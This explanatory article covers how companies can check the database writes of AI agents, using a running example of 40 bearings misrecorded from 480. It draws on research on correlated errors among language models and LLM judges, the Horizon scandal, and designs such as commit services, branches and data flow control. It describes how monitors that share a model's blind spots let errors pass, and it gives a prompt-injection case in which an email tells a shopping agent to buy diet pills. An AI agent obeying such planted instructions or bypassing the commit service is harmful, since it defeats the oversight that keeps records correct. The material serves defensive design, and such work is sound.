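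- Access rights determine who can change the check, its inputs and its results. An agent that can edit a rule, or overwrite the record the rule compares against, can defeat the check by accident.
- People and incentives also matter. A warehouse team that has to explain every delayed delivery has a reason to wave deliveries through.

Evidence, method and specification determine whether a check can notice an error. Access rights and incentives determine whether the company acts on it.

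### Four checks on the 40 bearings

The stock agent had recorded 40 cartons as 40 bearings because it ignored the column with the number per carton. The company could have checked the receipt in at least four ways:

| Check | Evidence | Method | Specification | Access rights | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the stock agent again | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Have another model read the stock table | Shared | Different | Partly shared | Shared, if it uses the common login | Shared |
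| Rule that stock must not be negative | Shared | Different | Different | Different, if agents cannot edit rules | Shared |
| Compare the receipt with the supplier's delivery note | Different | Different | Different | Different, since the supplier keeps a copy | Partly different |

Asking the stock agent again can catch a random slip, because a language model's output varies from run to run, but it helps much less with a mistake the model tends to make every time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these two kinds of error in tests where small models estimated quantities. Answers scattered independently around the average for their question and run, so averaging more of them removes the scatter. But the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 on the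 measures least affected by outliers.

Another company's model might do better, but the stock table gives it only a bearing, a date and the number 40. It could flag the 40 only if it also had earlier receipts, all around 480, to compare it with.

The rule differs from the agent in three of the five respects and still accepts the figure of 40 bearings, because the recorded stock has gone up from zero. It would reject the sale of a 41st bearing, but that sale never happens because the sales agent refuses any order larger than the recorded stock.

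Only the comparison with the delivery note brings new evidence, namely the column that the stock agent ignored when it read the same note. A program that multiplies 40 cartons by 12 gets 480 and rejects the receipt. A language model told to "check the receipt against the note" could compare 40 with 40 and approve it. Even a correct comparison would approve 480 if the supplier had packed only 38 cartons, so someone has to count the cartons to find that error.

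### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the agents at a larger company make 10,000 writes a day and 2% of them are wrong, which is 200 errors. A check that misses 10% of these errors leaves 20 in the database, while one that shares the writer's blind spots and misses 60% leaves 120. If each check also rejects 1% of the 9,800 correct writes, each adds 98 false alarms.

| | Misses 10% of errors | Misses 60% of errors |
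|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 180 | 80 |
| Errors left | 20 | 120 |
| False alarms | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 65% | 45% |
| Share of all writes judged correctly | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The last row shows how a company could buy the wrong check. The two checks differ by one percentage point in overall accuracy, because almost all writes are correct and both checks handle those equally well. To see the sixfold difference in remaining errors, the company has to test each check on writes it knows to be wrong, of the kind its own agents produce.

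A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If it misses 10% of errors, independently of the first check, it would cut the 20 errors the first missed to 2. An exact copy of the first check would leave all 20, just as extra replicas in the beta-factor model don't protect against a shared cause of failure.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers argued about what makes a check independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output wins. The case for its reliability depends on the assumption that programs written independently will also fail independently.

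In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically. They had students at two American universities write programs for a simulated anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar echoes, check them against 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

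Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine in California, on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a figure that follows from the published test statistic. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

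Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program with this fault failed 231 times because of it and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most experience of this type of software made several of them.

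### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the student programmers' work a casual process, said 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software, and conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

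Knight and Leveson answered that programs had to pass the 200 tests just to enter the experiment, and that the students also did their own testing. They added that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. As for the different results, they could find no evidence that the study the critics relied on most had tested independence. It had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did run the statistical test and also rejected independence.

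Knight and Leveson clearly had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. They acknowledged in their 1986 paper that their result came from one small program, might not extend to others, and did not show N-version programming to be useless.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too, which is true of a missile interceptor. Joseph's point is stronger for databases, because a database can hold a write for a few minutes while someone looks at it. If two agents misread a note in different ways, their disagreement would still expose the problem.

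### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on input x. Hire two of them at random. On a given input, the probability that the first program fails is θ(x), and the same holds for the second. Since the two hires are independent, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

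P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Substituting this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Assuming independence gives E[θ]² as the probability that both checks fail. The true probability is higher by the variance of θ, so the assumption underestimates the risk unless every input is equally hard.

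The same formula applies to AI agents if θ(x) is the proportion of available agents that would misread delivery note x. Suppose one note in 30 has a confusing layout that 60% of agents misread in the same way, and no agent misreads any other note. The average error rate is 0.6/30, or 2%. If errors were independent, a writer and a checker would both be wrong on 0.02² of the notes, or 4 in 10,000. Instead, they are both wrong on 0.6²/30, or 120 in 10,000. The dependent check in the earlier example left these same 120 errors, even though the checker here is right on 98% of all notes.

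A checker that finds different notes hard does much better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs developed by different methods and finds that this lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. In the notation used here, if φ(x) is the probability that the other kind of checker fails on x, then

P(both fail) = E[θ]E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ).

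The covariance is zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and negative if one method tends to succeed where the other fails. A program that multiplies cartons by contents is unaffected by the confusing layout. It might fail on notes where the contents column is blank, but an agent may well read those correctly.

### Language models and their shared mistakes

Companies often hope to get this kind of difference by using a checker from another AI company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. The first test used 71 language models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The actual rate was 60% on average. On a second set of questions,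 with 349 models and usually more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also shared more of their mistakes with each other, even after allowing for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Its measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions.

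Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this overlap, though probably only a small part, since every good model would then seem to make the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having a wrong key. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by 5.3%, so the paper concludes that wrong keys are not the main source. It is less clear how far results from multiple-choice tests carry over to database work. A tempting wrong option pulls several models towards the same mistake, while an agent reading a delivery note has no list of options. The carton column may have a similar effect, though, by making one particular misreading tempting.

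Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model had to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known right choice, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly better than one of them alone, while three independent models with 92% accuracy would reach about 98%.

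The paper converts such correlations into an effective number of independent voters. With n models and an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the three frontier models this gives 1.4. For a group of ten older and smaller judges, built from five models with two prompts each, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number 3.5. The effective number measures how much information the votes contain and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, because the small models made different mistakes. Yet the majority was right in 91.5% of the same cases, less often than the three frontier models by themselves, so a checker has to be accurate as well as make different mistakes. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed group was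 right more often than they were.

Averages over pairs of models also don't show how often every model is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can only choose among the answers the models give, so it can't correct an error they all make. All 67 models in his test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems. That was about twice the share that a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted, although the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems.

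### When one model judges another

Many companies now use a language model as a judge, which grades or approves another model's output. At the supplier, a judge might read each receipt and mark it as correct or suspicious.

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own view of what is right. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The judge then marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong wherever its own were mistaken.

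Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers found a correlation but did not show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its capability.

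Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* concludes that a shared failure looks exactly like successful corroboration. It recommends treating unanimous agreement on an unusual case as a possible warning, and combining model judges with human review and fixed rules. The first recommendation is hard to apply to ordinary records, because agents agree on thousands of correct receipts every day and nothing about the 40 bearings looks unusual.

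### What a partly dependent check still catches

A dependent check can still be worth having. The check that misses 60% of errors still removes 80 wrong records a day, so a company would be worse off without it.

Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for their single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been closer to 0.000001. Voting therefore worked far less well than the theory predicted, but it still removed about 94% of the failures.

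In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and got 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

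Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence for the method. But more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting protected well against choosing an unusually bad program, but hardly at all against the common geometric mistake.

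Voting among several versions of a program also gives a partial benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when one model had written all the versions.

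Voting can also lower accuracy when it replaces a better method. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they outvoted the ones that were right.

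The greater danger is probably that people drop other safeguards because they trust the check. Avizienis suggested that combining several versions of a program might let developers skip some testing of each one, which saves money only if the versions fail independently. A company makes the same assumption of independence if it stops comparing receipts with delivery notes because a second model now reviews every entry.

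A company can at least measure the risk before relying on a check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, such as flight controls, because the failures are too rare to count. Stock records are easier to test. If 2% of writes are wrong, a sample of 5,000 contains about 100 errors, and someone who compares the sample with the paperwork can count how many the check missed.

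### Horizon: a person without the evidence

A human reviewer thinks differently from an AI model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and it cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the reviewer also needs something to compare the AI system's figure with.

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was conventional software with no AI agents. The subpostmasters who ran the branches entered each transaction and regularly counted their cash and stock. Horizon calculated how much there should have been. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

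Someone who had served the customers counted the banknotes and compared them with the total in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The count could show that the two figures disagreed, but not which was wrong. In October 2015, for example, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received one delivery of £8,000 in cash. Horizon recorded it four times, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. To prove an error like that, a subpostmaster had to show that Horizon had recorded money that never arrived, but the detailed transaction record was in Horizon itself. Fujitsu held the full record, and branches could see only limited reports.

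Horizon also did badly on access rights and incentives. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, and that software faults could make accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office sought the missing money from subpostmasters, investigated them and brought most of the prosecutions itself. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 of the convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

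In some cases, evidence existed outside Horizon because banks and other companies whose services the branches sold kept their own records. The Post Office compared some of these records with the branch accounts and issued corrections. But the Post Office also controlled this comparison, so a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall had to ask the organisation demanding the money to look for the fault in its own system.

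## Checks made before a write takes effect

An independent check is most useful before the commit, because until then no other agent can read the wrong figure and act on it. If a check had rejected the parts supplier's receipt of 40 bearings, nobody would have had to repair anything. But checking at this stage delays correct writes too, so a company has to decide which writes justify the delay. The simplest checks are rules inside the database. Stronger ones use outside evidence or keep the agent away from the live data altogether.

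### Database constraints

The supplier's database already checks every write against its permissions and constraints. The receipt of 40 bearings passes them all:

| Rule | What the stock agent sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The login must have permission to add receipts | The shared login | Pass |
| The quantity must be a whole number above zero | 40 | Pass |
| The quantity must not be missing | 40 | Pass |
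| The product must exist in the product table | A bearing the company sells | Pass |
| No two receipts may have the same delivery number | A new delivery number | Pass |

Database constraints still catch mistakes that agents make. tianpan.co describes an agent that sends an order amount as text when the receiving program needs a number. The program drops the amount without an error and creates an order for $0. A constraint that requires an amount above zero would reject the order.

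Unique constraints can stop a retry from writing the same record twice. When a tool call that places an order times out, the agent can't tell whether the write went through, and a retry may create a second order. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every retry. With a unique constraint on the key, the database rejects the duplicate.

The supplier could also add a tighter rule that a receipt should be a multiple of 12, since the bearings come in cartons of 12. This rule would have caught the error, because 40 isn't a multiple of 12, but partly by luck. A delivery of 48 cartons entered as 48 bearings would pass. The rule would also reject a correct receipt if a customer returned five bearings. Constraints take little time to run, and most of the work is in writing them and dealing with the exceptions.

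### Conditional writes

A constraint looks at the new value and ignores how old the agent's information is, so it can't prevent a lost update. A conditional write can. Each row has a version number that goes up with every change, and the agent's write goes through only if the version is still the one it read:

```
read quantity and version        # 480, version 7
decide what to write             # takes 15 seconds
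update the row:
    set quantity = 280, version = 8
    only if version = 7
if no row changed:
    read again and decide again
```

The database compares the version and changes the row in one step, so no other write can come in between. Amazon's Enactors lacked this comparison.

Conditional writes fail more often for agents than for ordinary programs, because agents take longer to decide what to write. Suppose other programs change the row at random times, every 30 seconds on average. The probability that the row stays unchanged for t seconds is e^(−t/30). An ordinary program that takes 0.05 seconds fails about once in 600 attempts. An agent that takes 15 seconds fails 39% of the time and needs about 1.65 attempts per write, and each new attempt means running the language model again.

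It often helps to make the write depend on the fact that matters instead of the version. For example, a sale of 200 bearings could subtract 200 from the stock only if at least 200 remain. The sale could then still go through if another agent had sold ten bearings in the meantime.

The condition protects only the records it mentions. If the support agent cancels an order because the goods haven't left the warehouse, the condition has to cover the dispatch record as well as the order. A badly written retry can also bypass the check by fetching the new version number and resending the old quantity. The receipt of 40 bearings would pass because the stock agent's information was up to date, even though the agent had misread it.

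### The Clark-Wilson model

In the 1980s, most discussion of computer security was about keeping information secret, and the US Department of Defense had set criteria for protecting classified data. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses care more about whether their data is correct. They built a model of integrity from practices that were already common in commercial data processing. It has four main parts:

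- Protected data is the data that has to stay correct, such as the stock table.
- Certified procedures are the only programs that may change protected data. Someone examines each one and certifies that if the data is correct before it runs, the data will be correct afterwards.
- Verification procedures test whether the protected data is correct at a given moment.
- Separation of duties divides a task among several people, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

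If a verification procedure finds the stock table correct on Monday, and only certified procedures change it during the week, the table should still be correct on Friday, so the company doesn't have to recount the stock after every change.

The argument depends on what "correct" means. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge web page, explains that a company's data is a model of something physical, so people can count the stock and compare it with the list. A verification procedure that only looks for negative quantities tests much less than a stock count does. A procedure that accepts any positive number as a receipt should be certified only if a receipt needs nothing more than a positive number to be correct.

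In a purchase with separation of duties, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third pays the bill, so a false record usually requires two of them to conspire. The supplier's purchasing, stock and billing agents seem to divide the work this way, but they share one login, so the database can't stop the billing agent from recording a delivery. The agents may also run on the same language model, in which case two of them can make the same mistake without conspiring.

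### Agents that may only propose

A language model is poorly suited to be a certified procedure, because nobody can show that it will handle every delivery note correctly. It fits better in the role of a clerk whose entries a certified procedure has to check. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, similarly recommends separating planning from action enough that someone or something can still check, delay or block a decision before it has consequences.

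At the supplier, this could work as follows:

1. The stock agent gets a login that can add rows to a table of proposals and can't change the stock table. It proposes a receipt of 40 bearings and gives the delivery number.
2. A short conventional program, the commit service, reads the proposal. It has a different login, the only one that can change the stock table.
3. The service fetches the delivery note from the manufacturer's electronic records and finds 40 cartons of 12.
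4. It calculates 480, refuses the proposal and tells the agent why.
5. The agent proposes 480. The service checks this figure too, commits it with a conditional write and records what it compared.

This design catches the error with the 40 bearings and any receipt for a delivery that never happened. It also limits what an agent can destroy, because the supplier can leave "delete the stock table" off the list of proposals the agent can make.

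The service has to fetch the evidence itself and read it without the agent's language model, or it could repeat the agent's mistake. The agent also must not have access to the service's password, or it could bypass the service.

The main drawback is that someone has to write a rule for each type of change and find evidence to go with it. That is fairly easy for receipts and invoices but much harder for the support agent's note that a bearing is scarce, because no outside document records whether it is. Proposals without usable evidence have to go to a person, go through unchecked or wait.

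### When people have to approve

There may be far too many proposals for a person to review each one. If agents make 10,000 writes a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the work takes almost 56 hours, or a full working day for seven people. Because almost all the writes are correct, approvers may stop reading them or speed up. At two seconds per proposal, one person could get through all 10,000 in a day, but wouldn't have time to open a delivery note to check any of them.

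This is a strong argument against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one against asking them to approve a few things.

With risk tiers, the company sorts proposals by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. The commit service might handle receipts that match a delivery note, while one person approves those without a note and two people approve any deletion. If 2% of the 10,000 proposals go to one person, reviewing each for two minutes takes under seven hours. Choosing the tiers is difficult. A receipt for 40 bearings looks low-risk because the number is small, but the real delivery was 12 times as large. A rule based on missing or conflicting evidence would work better here than one based on size. The agent shouldn't choose the tier, because if it has misread a note, it will probably consider its proposal routine.

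Sampling means checking a random selection thoroughly. If a proportion p of proposals is wrong, a sample of n contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of proposals are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that the stock agent keeps misreading a certain type of note, but it is unlikely to stop any particular mistake. If people check 150 of 10,000 proposals, each wrong one has only a 1.5% chance of being in the sample.

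Planted errors can show whether approvers still read the writes they approve. If an approver passes 14 of 20 planted errors, the approval check misses about 70% of such errors. Someone has to make sure the planted errors never reach the stock table.

Limits on size and rate work even when nobody is watching. If an agent can make r payments an hour of at most c pounds each, and someone notices a problem after t hours, the agent can have paid out at most r × c × t. For ten payments an hour of up to £500 each over eight hours, that is £40,000. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have stopped Cloudflare's clean-up task after it deleted 20 blocks of internet addresses instead of about 1,100.

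Limits catch bursts and very large changes, so they would miss the 40 bearings. But allowing the purchasing agent to order each part only once a month would slow later orders and give the warehouse workers more time to notice the cartons piling up. Limits also block unusual but correct work, such as restocking before a busy season. If a limit applied to the supplier's shared login, one runaway agent could use up the allowance of the other four.

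### Working on a branch

Checking proposed changes one at a time works badly when they only make sense together. For example, an agent that has to correct the prices of 2,000 products can use a database branch to work on a separate copy while everyone else continues to use the live data.

Databases have long offered ways to copy data or undo a change, but few can compare two copies and combine them. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang et al., 2026) adds these abilities to MatrixOne, a cloud database, using four operations borrowed from the version-control system Git. A snapshot names the data as it stands at one moment, and a branch is a new table that starts from a snapshot. A diff lists the rows that differ between two versions, and a merge applies a branch's changes to the live table.

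The merge compares three versions, because the live table may have changed while the agent was working:

| Record | When the branch began | Live table now | Branch now | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump price | 90 | 95 | 90 | Keeps 95 |
| Valve price | 20 | 22 | 25 | Conflict |
| Bearings in stock | 0 | 0 | 40 | Takes 40 |

Only the valve causes a conflict, because both sides changed it differently. The user decides in advance whether to stop the merge on a conflict, keep the live value or take the branch's value. The wrong bearing count merges without warning because nobody else changed that row, so a merge without conflicts can still contain errors.

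A merge without conflicts doesn't show that the merged changes are compatible. Suppose 200 bearings remain and two agents, on separate branches, each add an order for all of them. The orders are different rows, so both merge, and the company has now promised 400 bearings. To prevent this, the company has to check the merged data against its rules again before anyone else sees it.

A branch lets people and programs examine changes before they take effect. A reviewer can read the diff, and a test can count how many prices fell by more than half. The reviewer makes one decision instead of 2,000, but a diff of 2,000 rows can be as tiring to read as 2,000 separate proposals. Tests on the whole branch are probably more reliable than a person reading the diff.

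Branches can take little time and storage to create when they share unchanged data. Gou and colleagues branched a 100-gigabyte table in 0.2 seconds using about 300 kilobytes of extra storage, whereas a full copy took almost two minutes and 34 gigabytes. Comparing two versions with 1,000 changed rows took 0.19 seconds, while an ordinary query took 316 seconds to give the same answer. Some comparisons took far longer when the table had no primary key, a column that identifies each row. Six of the seven authors work for MatrixOne's developer and ran the tests on their own server, so these figures need independent confirmation.

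A database branch also isolates only an agent's changes to the database. Ang and colleagues point out in *Agentic Data Environments* that agents also use files, running programs and outside services. If only the database is branched, a program may keep using information it stored about the old version. Ang's group is developing a tool that copies the state of the whole computer, but it can't take back an email sent to a manufacturer. An agent working on a branch should therefore have only simulated versions of tools that act on the outside world, or no access to such tools.

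### What BranchBench measured

Agents may need far more branches than human developers, because they can try many solutions in parallel and throw most of them away. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing databases could handle this workload. Its benchmark program repeatedly creates a branch, changes data or table definitions on it, runs queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes deletes the branch.

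They used a database of warehouses, customers and orders, and five workloads:

- In software development, five workers build and test features on branches of branches.
- In failure reproduction, one worker replays past transactions on ten branches to find the one that caused an error.
- In data cleaning, ten workers try different repairs and compare the results.
- In tree search, ten workers explore up to 1,000 sequences of decisions, such as which warehouse should fill each order.
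- In simulation, 1,000 workers each play out a possible future on a branch of their own.

None of the six systems completed all five workloads within the two-hour limit. Dolt, a database modelled on Git, completed three, the most of any system. It finished only 170 of 1,000 steps in the tree search and became so slow in the simulation that the researchers couldn't collect its final results. Neon, a cloud version of PostgreSQL, completed only failure reproduction, mainly because its service allowed no more than 20 active branches at once. Two basic PostgreSQL methods completed failure reproduction and the simulation, in which each branch can be deleted straight after use. Xata completed none, but this is weak evidence about its design because the company disabled the researchers' access during the tests.

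Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, so queries stay fast, but it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt runs all branches in one process, which makes them quick to create, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. The comparison isn't entirely even because Dolt ran on the researchers' own rented server, while they reached Neon's service over a network.

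Newer systems may be faster. Gou and colleagues report times of about 2 minutes for their system and 32 minutes for Dolt on the software development workload.

These limits hardly matter for the parts supplier, because five agents with a branch each would stay well below them. The ability to compare and merge branches should matter more to it. Of the systems Ang and colleagues tested, only Dolt fully supported both, and a company can't easily check changes that its database can't list. BranchBench measures speed and storage, with a single task and no other users. It doesn't test whether anyone notices a bad change before the merge.

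### Rules about where data comes from

Permissions and constraints don't cover how data flows from one place to another. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind BranchBench, wants to address this with data flow control, a method that checks which rows were used to make a new row.

Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, presents a small language for such rules. With it, the supplier could require every receipt to come from a delivery note:

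```
SOURCE REQUIRED DeliveryNotes SINK Receipts
CONSTRAINT Receipts.delivery = DeliveryNotes.delivery
  AND Receipts.quantity =
      DeliveryNotes.cartons * DeliveryNotes.per_carton
ON FAIL KILL
```

The source is the table the data must come from, and the sink is the table that receives it. If the stock agent sends the number 40 without drawing on a delivery note, the write fails. If the agent copies the number of cartons from the note, the write also fails, because the value should be 40 × 12 rather than 40. `KILL` cancels the whole command, while `REMOVE` would drop only the rows that break the rule.

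A program between the agent and the database adds the rule to each command before the command runs. This is much faster than recording the full history of every row, which can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. In tests on five database systems, Summers measured almost no slowdown on average, although one type of query was noticeably slower.

The language can express other rules. In an accounting example, one rule prevents an agent from deducting more than half the cost of a meal. Another rule cancels an entire insert if the total expenses exceed a limit. A third allows a purchase order to move from "created" to "approved" only if the approver is on the list of managers.

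The evidence is mixed on whether a language model could enforce such rules instead. Ang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether database queries broke a trivial rule, such as keeping an average quantity below 30. The models reached an F1 score of only 0.4, where 1 would mean that they found every violation and raised no false alarms. But they saw only the first 100 rows of each result, which may not be enough to work out an average. In another test, Summers sent a database 1,000 status changes, 30% of which the rules prohibited. Neither GPT-5.2 nor data flow control made a mistake, but data flow control was about 100 times faster. A fixed rule seems the better choice whenever someone can write one down.

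Data flow control has two important limitations. It needs the delivery notes to be in a table that the stock agent can't edit, and it checks each command separately. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that a series of queries can break a rule even when each query is permitted. For instance, an agent could get around a limit on total expenses by splitting one large insert into ten small ones.

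*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from database commands to tool calls. The system treats each call as a proposed row in a table, checks it against the rules, and runs the tool only if it passes. If the call fails, the system tells the agent which rule the call broke and which records to use. In one test, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again, but an email the agent reads during checkout contains an instruction to buy diet pills. The system blocks the pills because they don't come from the user's order history, and directs the agent back to the shirt.

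Across four sets of tests, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and the agents completed up to 12.7% more of their tasks. These results are good evidence that an explained refusal can help an agent recover, but weaker evidence about everyday mistakes, because many of the tests involved planted attacks and the researchers wrote or generated the rules with those tests in mind.

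### Staged release

Some errors show up only when programs use the new data, so a staged release lets a change take effect in a few places first. A company might send a new configuration file to 1% of its machines, compare their errors with those of the other 99%, and continue to 10% and then to all of them only if nothing looks wrong. Programs can compare the errors and restore the old file automatically.

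Releasing Cloudflare's oversized file in stages would probably have contained the problem in November 2025, because machines crashed soon after they received the file. The company would have had to compare bot scores as well as errors to catch the false scores from the older proxy.

The first stage also needs enough traffic to reveal rare faults. If a bad file breaks one request in 10,000 and the first machines handle 1,000 requests, the chance of encountering the fault is less than 10%. With 50,000 requests, it is over 99%. But waiting for more traffic takes time, and Cloudflare's file changed every five minutes. With three stages of ten minutes each, five newer versions would be waiting by the time the first had reached every machine.

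A shared database record is difficult to release in stages because all readers see the same row. The supplier can't sensibly show 40 bearings to one agent and 0 to the others. But it can release changes to the agents themselves in stages. A new version of the stock agent could handle one delivery in 20 for the first month, while someone compares its entries with the delivery notes.

### Matching designs to errors

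| Type of error | Example | Suitable design | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible value | An order for $0 | Constraint | A rule that someone has declared |
| Repeated write | A second order after a timeout | Unique constraint | The same key on every retry |
| Outdated decision | An old stock count replaces a newer one | Conditional write | A condition on every record the decision used |
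| Plausible but wrong value | 40 bearings instead of 480 | Commit service or data flow control | A delivery note the agent can't edit |
| Invented record | A receipt for a delivery that never came | Commit service or data flow control | A complete set of delivery notes |
| Runaway series of changes | 1,100 deletions in 50 minutes | Rate limit | A realistic figure for normal work |
| Large set of related changes | Wrong prices for 2,000 products | Branch | Tests or a reviewer before the merge |
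| Harmful configuration | A file that crashes every machine | Staged release | Enough traffic in the first stage |
| False evidence | A note for 40 cartons when 38 arrived | None of these | Someone who counts the cartons |

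## Finding and undoing wrong records afterwards

Some errors get past every check made before the commit. At the larger company, with 10,000 writes a day, even the better of the two checks let 20 wrong records a day into the database. Somebody then has to find those records, work out what people and agents have done because of them, and repair as much as possible.

### Loud and quiet failures

A deleted table is a loud failure, because programs that need it stop with an error. The receipt for 40 bearings is a quiet failure, because every program that reads it carries on. Explain Analyze's *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, a post on a database blog, combines this distinction with another one, whether the company can still reverse the damage:

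| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | An agent deletes the price list, and last night's backup still has it | An agent deletes the price list and every backup |
| Quiet | Someone finds the wrong receipt on the evening of the delivery | Someone finds it after months of needless orders and refused sales |

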